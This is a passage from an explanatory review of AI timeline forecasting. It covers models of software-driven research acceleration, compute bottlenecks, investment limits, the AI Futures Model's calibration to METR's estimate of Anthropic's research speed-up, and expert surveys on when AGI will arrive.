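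Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and ten doublings take 7.5 years. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and ten take 14 years.

The starting speed can matter more than which exponent is larger. Davidson expected that AI able to do all the research would raise the labour going into software more than tenfold, so the first doubling would take a month or less. If it takes a month, ten doublings take 7.5 months when progress is speeding up and 14 months when it is slowing down. A feedback loop that eventually dies out could therefore still produce many years' worth of progress in one year.

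To estimate λ/β, researchers usually assume that software has improved at a steady rate. The effect of extra research must then have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so that:

λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research input by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the logarithm of annual growth in AI efficiency at fixed performance (about 2.5×) by the logarithm of annual growth in laboratory staff (about 2.4×). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research input both triple each year. Tadepalli also lists an estimate from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson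 and Thomas Houlden) and one from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's study of chess programs.

| Estimate from | Evidence | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI systems, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
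| Cunningham and colleagues | Training efficiency, laboratory inputs | 1 | None given |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, and the choice of input measure can move an estimate from above 1 to below it. Ho and Whitfill also measured research input for language models by OpenAI's compute and staff. The growth rates of those inputs imply a ratio of about 0.96, half the ratio they got by counting papers. Neither measure is good. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that one component of the Transformer drew on. OpenAI's inputs don't include academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the ratio.

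The growth of A is also poorly measured, as discussed in the previous section. The ratio from Cunningham and colleagues would double if the yearly efficiency gain were tenfold, Epoch AI's later best guess, rather than threefold. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress can keep accelerating by itself, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

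#### Partial automation

The calculation with R = k·A assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI work a chip can do on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to grow fast enough relative to the difficulty of finding ideas. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the pace of research, while growth in capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks.

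The estimated ratios, which must both exceed 1, were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warned against reading this figure as a probability, because the simulations draw on wide ranges of historical data. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

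Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much each gain in capability has to help researchers. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. If λ/β is 1, a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point to make research about 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues spread over the 16 points between two Claude models to get about 9% per point. They thought the fourfold gain was an overestimate but that the return per point was rising, so the comparison only shows that the threshold had probably not been reached by the spring.

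Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, give more weight to the upper estimates. They calculate that if λ/β stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They also list possible obstacles: training runs can take three months or more, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly, and some tasks may stay hard to automate. The most studied obstacle is the compute needed for experiments.

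### Whether experiments hold research back

New algorithms need testing, and tests use chips. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the researchers may end up waiting for experiments to finish. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity formula:

R = [w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI) and w is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to R = 2KL/(K + L). If K and L both start at 1, R is 1. With compute held fixed, ten times as much labour raises R to about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

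The table shows how many times output rises for other elasticities, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour makes a modest difference when AI adds the equivalent of ten times the staff, but an enormous one when it adds a thousand times. Records of how laboratories worked with human staff provide little evidence about the second case. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an elasticity of 0.83 means that even unlimited superintelligent labour speeds up software progress by at most about 30 times. That ceiling would prevent infinite acceleration but still allow decades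 of ordinary progress in a year or two.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for explosive growth in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts, so λ has to be larger. If it is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They found this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

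They then estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace staff with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, the companies bought much more of it, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. They made this change because frontier models keep growing, and a test on a model a thousandth of their size may not show what works at full scale. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, although the price of a single FLOP fell. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity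 of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data don't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute. This fixed ratio affects the second version most, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The ratio is also doubtful. It came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't bias the results, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could bias both.

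Ho and Whitfill considered the middle case, an elasticity of 1, with compute making up about two thirds of research spending. If compute is fixed, the effective value of λ/β falls to a third of its original value. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their estimates fall below 1. A forecaster can therefore accept the most favourable figure in the earlier table and still conclude that software progress would slow after full automation.

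Work from 2026 has not resolved the conflict. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They also point out that if most algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs, as the Transformer did, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for the chips that make them useful. But they also report that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thought AI labour was worth diverting chips to, although the share must have started very small to grow that fast.

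How much a shortage of compute slows AI research probably depends mostly on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs, and better AI researchers might learn to do it more accurately or choose fewer, more informative tests. Ho and Whitfill proposed measuring the bottleneck directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Only a few companies could run the most useful version of this experiment, because checking whether an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier training run.

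### Making investment a choice

Unlike the research loop, the spending loop needs new money, so it depends on someone deciding to invest. In Davidson's model, investors increase their spending when automation reaches 6%, whatever return they expect. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, instead derives investment from a choice between consuming now and producing more later.

*GATE* has three connected parts. In the first, spending on chips, factories and research produces effective compute. The second converts effective compute into automation by widening the range of tasks AI can do and increasing the number of AI workers available for each task. The third calculates how much the economy produces with human labour, AI and other capital. A single planner then divides that output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time.

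The planner invests heavily in AI before automation arrives if the later gains are large enough. Adjustment costs limit this investment, because expanding chip factories and data centres very quickly costs more than expanding them slowly. Users can also make the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires. It then learns from results as they arrive, and generally invests more cautiously than a planner who knows the requirement. Another option makes the planner undervalue the benefits of research to the rest of society, as private companies tend to do.

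In a fixed-trend model, the training requirement only sets the amount of compute that must be reached. In GATE, where investment is a choice, it also affects how fast the economy approaches that amount, because early investment is more attractive when the requirement looks affordable. Forecasters who disagree about the requirement should therefore usually disagree about future spending too, so entering their different requirements into one fixed spending path leaves out part of the disagreement.

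GATE is less useful for predicting what laboratories will do in a given year, because its benevolent planner can draw on the savings of the whole economy, while a real laboratory has to raise money from investors and lenders. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

### Limits on spending in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues reported in September 2026 that AI laboratories' revenue had been growing about 3× a year, with outliers such as Anthropic. Outside investment still funded most of the laboratories' spending. Their budgets therefore depended mainly on what investors expected AI to earn later, and better AI led to more compute largely by raising those expectations.

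A company can grow its revenue quickly and still need outside money. A hypothetical company with revenue of $10 billion and costs of $15 billion has a shortfall of $5 billion. If its revenue triples each year while its costs grow 3.5×, the rate at which training costs have been rising, then after two years it has revenue of $90 billion, costs of $184 billion and a shortfall of $94 billion. Even if costs only tripled each year, the shortfall would reach $45 billion. If investors became more cautious, such a company would have to slow its compute growth well before it reached any technical limit.

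Nobody outside the laboratories has a good estimate of how strongly this loop responds to progress. Cunningham and colleagues say the missing measurement is how much a given gain in capability changes the cost of raising money by selling shares or borrowing. They left the economic loops out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

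The supply of chips is a separate limit. One company with more money can buy a larger share of them, but all companies together can't buy more than exist. The total supply grew about 3.3× a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, faster than the 2.3× that *AI in 2030* had projected. At the higher rate, a single training run would need every chip in the world after about nine years, compared with less than five at the projected rate.

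Money would probably run out first. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost rises 3.5× a year, it reaches $1 trillion in five and a half years. A trillion dollars is about 1% of world output, the level at which Davidson's model caps spending. Spending more than that would require AI to make the economy much larger, which is the broadest version of the feedback. There is little evidence of this so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

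Local opposition has also started to restrict data centre construction. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 after protests, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues quote. They put the value of projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion.

### How much a slowdown would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

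In their model, compute contributes twice. It pays for larger training runs, and it pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. They used the research equation from above, but with experiment compute as the only research input. If training and experiment compute grow together, the result is a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

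Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a milestone that was two years away would take four years instead.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, as reported in the press. In that projection, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown.

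One test of the model compared small and large versions within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, roughly as the model requires, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of the range. This supports the link between training compute and ability. It does not test the assumption that compute alone drives algorithmic progress, and the size of the delay depends heavily on that assumption.

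Newer measurements fit the proportional link between compute growth and horizon growth less well. Tadepalli cites METR's later finding that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, while training compute kept growing at about 5× a year. Unless experiment compute grew faster in the same period, something else was contributing to the horizon's growth. A faster trend also means that models reach more milestones before a slowdown starts, which would shorten the delay for month-long tasks.

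The assumption about research input rules out any acceleration driven by software alone. The paper acknowledges this and also sketches a version in which research uses both compute and labour with an elasticity of 1. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, λ/β set to 1 and labour making up a third of research input, that version gives a rough estimate of how much AI systems doing research could compensate for slower compute growth. If compute growth halves and labour keeps growing as before, the time horizon grows at 56% of its earlier rate. To cancel the slowdown completely, research labour would have to grow about 60× a year, compared with 2.3× when it consisted of people. That rate is less extreme than it sounds if AI systems count as labour, because a laboratory can add copies by moving chips from other uses as well as by improving its software.

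If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments is well below 1, no amount of AI labour would make up for a shortage of experiments. Forecasters who think labour can easily replace experiments should therefore expect a large boost from AI researchers and only a short delay if funding runs out. Those who disagree should expect a smaller boost and give much more weight to whether investors keep paying for chips.

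## Calibrating forecasts to measured AI progress

Cotra's model, Davidson's model and GATE all base the training requirement on the human brain. By late 2025, the AI Futures Project thought AI systems' results on coding tasks, which had improved steadily enough to extrapolate, were better evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced what is usually called the AI Futures Model, which is built on those results. Its creators revised it in August 2026.

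They thought forecasts based on the brain had a surprisingly good record, and that much of the error in the later ones came from the assumed growth rates. With up-to-date figures for compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives a median AGI date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### The parts of the AI Futures Model

The model is a loop that starts from effective compute. More effective compute means more capable AI, which the August version expresses as a score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The model then calculates how much AI of that ability helps with two parts of research, coding and research taste.

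Coding at an AI company consists of many tasks of varying difficulty, and AI can do more of them as it improves. Adding AI's work to the human programmers' work gives the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's coding. The Automated Coder arrives when AI can do all of the tasks.

Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the December version, a top human researcher gets about 3.7 times as much progress out of each experiment as a median one. The model extends this relationship beyond human ability. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, an AI nine standard deviations above it gets 3.7^3, or about 50 times as much progress per experiment as the median researcher. This extrapolation is a guess, because nobody has observed a researcher that good.

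The two abilities combine as follows:

research effort = experiments run × progress per experiment

Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, through the constant-elasticity formula described earlier. Research effort improves algorithms, which raises effective compute and completes the feedback loop. The August version also accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a new algorithm, which makes very fast acceleration less likely.

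Only some of the settings come from data. One of the most important guesses in December was how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The forecasters had become less optimistic about this speed-up, which is largely why their new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of them was eager to compare the model's predictions with real-world data on the speed-up.

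### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The model's predicted date for the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute is needed to make it possible. Since August, the forecasters have estimated this amount from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and each forecaster chooses their own weights for the three methods.

#### Time horizon

The December version used only METR's time horizons. The forecaster extrapolates the trend and guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The trend need not be exponential, since slower compute growth could slow it and AI help with research could speed it up. Later doublings may also come more easily, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon.

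Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo reduced the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% success, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If AI has a one-hour horizon today and a working year is 2,000 hours, the old settings require 12.6 doublings, or 69 months, and the new ones require 11 doublings, or 44 months, so two fairly modest changes bring the date forward by about two years.

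The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it seemed to be two or three times shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons inferred from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a 20-fold difference equals 17 months of growth and a 33-fold difference equals 20 months.

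#### Coding uplift

The forecasters preferred coding uplift. An uplift of 1× means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the part above 1. If it grows exponentially, the wait is:

months = doubling time × log2[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20×. The uplift's excess over 1× has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

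| Inputs | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 |
| Threshold of 32× | 4.95 | 25 |
| Uplift now 1.2× | 6.6 | 33 |
| Uplift now 4× | 2.7 | 13 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 |

The most speculative input, the threshold, makes little difference. Present uplift matters more, and the evidence on it is poor. An experiment by METR found between 1.04× and 1.2×, but some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased the result downwards. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4× in an April survey. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

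The growth rate is a little easier to estimate, because the doubling time is unaffected if staff always exaggerate the part of the uplift above 1 by the same factor. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

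#### Revenue

Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The forecaster extrapolates this relationship and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. If that is 20 times present revenue, reaching it would take 1.3 years if revenue grows 10× a year and 1.9 years if it grows 5×. If it is 200 times present revenue, reaching it would take 2.3 or 3.3 years respectively.

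There is little basis for choosing between 20 and 200. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic grew partly by catching up with OpenAI, so its growth may slow to the field's rate. The forecasters assumed growth of 5× to 7× a year, although Anthropic had grown 10× a year for several years.

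All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. I am wary of treating this as three independent confirmations, since the methods share a projection of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster AI research had become at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had access to the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×.

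The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

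Part of the rise may be a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and an otherwise unchanged trend. Including unreleased models makes that reading hard to sustain. But dprkay (2026) replotted the data without the smaller Sonnet models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. A jump matters less for a forecast than a steeper slope because it may not happen again.

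In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

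Anthropic's own estimates were not far from METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. This agreement makes it less likely that METR misread the data, though both estimates rely on Anthropic's records.

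#### From 2× to 1.7×

Lifland and colleagues responded on 10 November. They estimated that METR's figures implied a 1.7× speed-up from AI alone. Splitting the acceleration in proportion to its logarithm gives about the same number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Other causes then account for the remaining factor of 1.15. The same calculation shows how much depends on METR's two estimates:

| Overall speed-up | AI's part if 50% is due to AI | AI's part if 80% is due to AI |
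|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.14× | 1.23× |
| 1.4× | 1.18× | 1.31× |
| 2× | 1.41× | 1.74× |
| 3× | 1.73× | 2.41× |

Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7× by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Forecasters outside the project had not expected rapid acceleration either. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, experts gave a median probability of 20.5% to a threefold acceleration, assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Superforecasters, people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave 18% under the same assumption.

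### Keeping the simulations that matched

The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with settings drawn from the forecaster's probability distributions. Lifland and colleagues kept the distributions but discarded every simulation that did not match the estimated speed-up in November 2026. The dates in the remaining simulations form the new forecast.

The median simulated date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In the median case, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring a 1.2× speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because progress accelerated less steeply in the simulations that passed both tests.

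Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, continuing at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
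| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The taste extrapolation gives a date in 2027 if the recent pace continues, without any further acceleration from AI, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the feedback loop. The forecast also relies on Anthropic's data, which underlie most of the table.

After weighing these results, all the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI (their term for AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

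#### What a model that has just failed can tell us

Filtering finds the settings under which the model would have predicted the observation, but it doesn't test whether the model itself is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had 90% confidence in the model, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and 10% confidence in an alternative that gave it a 30% chance. After the observation, confidence in the model falls to 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.030), or about 55%. The filtered dates assume the model is right, so they should get only about 55% of the weight in the forecast.

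The measurement is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3×, and nearly all of Kokotajlo's simulations had AI contributing less than 1.7×. Taking both into account would favour a smaller speed-up, and probably a later date, than filtering the simulations on 1.7×.

Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including poor settings and flaws in its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. February 2027 is best read as the date the model implies if its structure is right and the 1.7× figure is accurate. The forecasters also relied on several other methods, which suggests that they did not take the date much more literally.

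### Why faster progress requires much faster labour

A 1.7× speed-up of overall progress is a much bigger change than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, using a doubling of progress as the example.

Effective compute grows through algorithmic progress and increases in training compute. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, and that normally supplies half of the growth, it has to become three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If it normally supplies two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

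If labour and experiment compute matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, research output rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then become 4 to 9 times as productive to raise output 2 to 3 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 was 10×.

The same calculation shows that a 1.7× speed-up would require a labour uplift of about 4 to 6 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If labour accounts for only a third of research input, the required uplift is about 9 to 14 times. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. Taken at face value, METR's estimate is therefore evidence against a severe shortage of experiment compute, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips.

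In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that extra experiment compute contributed to the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of it, but did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which experiment compute at twice its trend level speeds up overall progress by 1.24×. On the logarithmic split used above, that would explain 31% of a doubling, more than METR left for all causes other than AI. Companies can't keep moving chips from other work indefinitely, so this part of the acceleration would be harder to sustain.

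#### Whether staff really work ten times faster

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift that reached 12× in October. This is close to Cotra's 10×, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had relied on a 7× uplift but came to find even that implausible. Tadepalli calculated that a company with that much uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI.

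OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts these answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3×, enough to speed up overall progress by only 1.10× to 1.12×. These figures somewhat understate AI's total contribution because they leave out whatever uplift GPT-5.2 already provided. Still, asking people what they would give up is probably better than asking them to estimate the uplift as a multiple, which invites large round numbers.

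In a discussion of a calculation by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter suggested that AI lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. If so, code output could rise severalfold while useful output hardly changes.

### Other causes of a faster trend

When reasoning models arrived, AI progress also sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, without much help from automation. A recent speed-up could likewise come from a new method or from work that several teams happened to finish at the same time.

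On 24 November, METR published a second analysis, which showed a jump in OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered an ordinary explanation. OpenAI might have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw did not claim to know that this had happened, but thought METR should have included it among the possible explanations. Such a catch-up would produce a steep trend for a few months, which would be of little use for forecasting the following year.

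Tadepalli also noted that Google DeepMind's latest public models had caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal models gave a company a decisive research advantage, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is weak evidence at best, because the gap between unreleased models may be larger.

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, METR's evidence covers only AI research. In the AI Futures Model, further AI research leads from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. People who expect late dates often dispute that step because they think AI will need data from other fields that research inside an AI company can't supply. They could accept all of METR's figures without changing their dates for AI that can do most human work.

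## How expert judgements are collected, pooled and compared

Most of the late dates for AGI come from surveys. Survey organisers, like modellers, make choices that affect the date. They decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine differing answers. In the largest survey discussed here, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the median by 69 years.

### Who answers

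AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the third round, reported in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it listed the researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After a pilot that compared paid and unpaid invitations, it offered everyone $50. About 8% of the emails bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

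That rate is not unusual for a survey of this size. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk would be no more likely to take part than others. However, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that they also expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for this bias would make the survey's median date slightly earlier.

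AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Judging by the phrase "sooner than we thought", the 2023 dates used below are probably later than the ones researchers would give now.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers a wider range of professions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions, and their skill may not carry over to AI. They underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI experts did, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd,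 2026).

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the sample. In 2025 and spring 2026, it asked where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. It also drew from six venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, although Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on opinion.

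Other forecasts are open to anyone. On the website Metaculus, people enter a probability distribution for a published question and can revise it at any time. The site pools these forecasts with a median that gives recent ones more weight, so the result can respond to news within days. Its best-known AGI question requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car, whereas LEAP's definition excludes physical work. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are similarly open. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reported that the markets' central estimates were in the 2030s.

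The earliest median forecast comes from an open survey with a much simpler design. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* takes the median of respondents' individual medians. Respondents to its 2025 round expected human-level AI by 2030.

| Survey and respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025, open to anyone | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
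| AI Impacts, 2023, 1,714 researchers | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| LEAP, spring 2026, superforecasters | AGI as the panel defines it, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP, spring 2026, experts | AGI as the panel defines it, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023, 774 researchers | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

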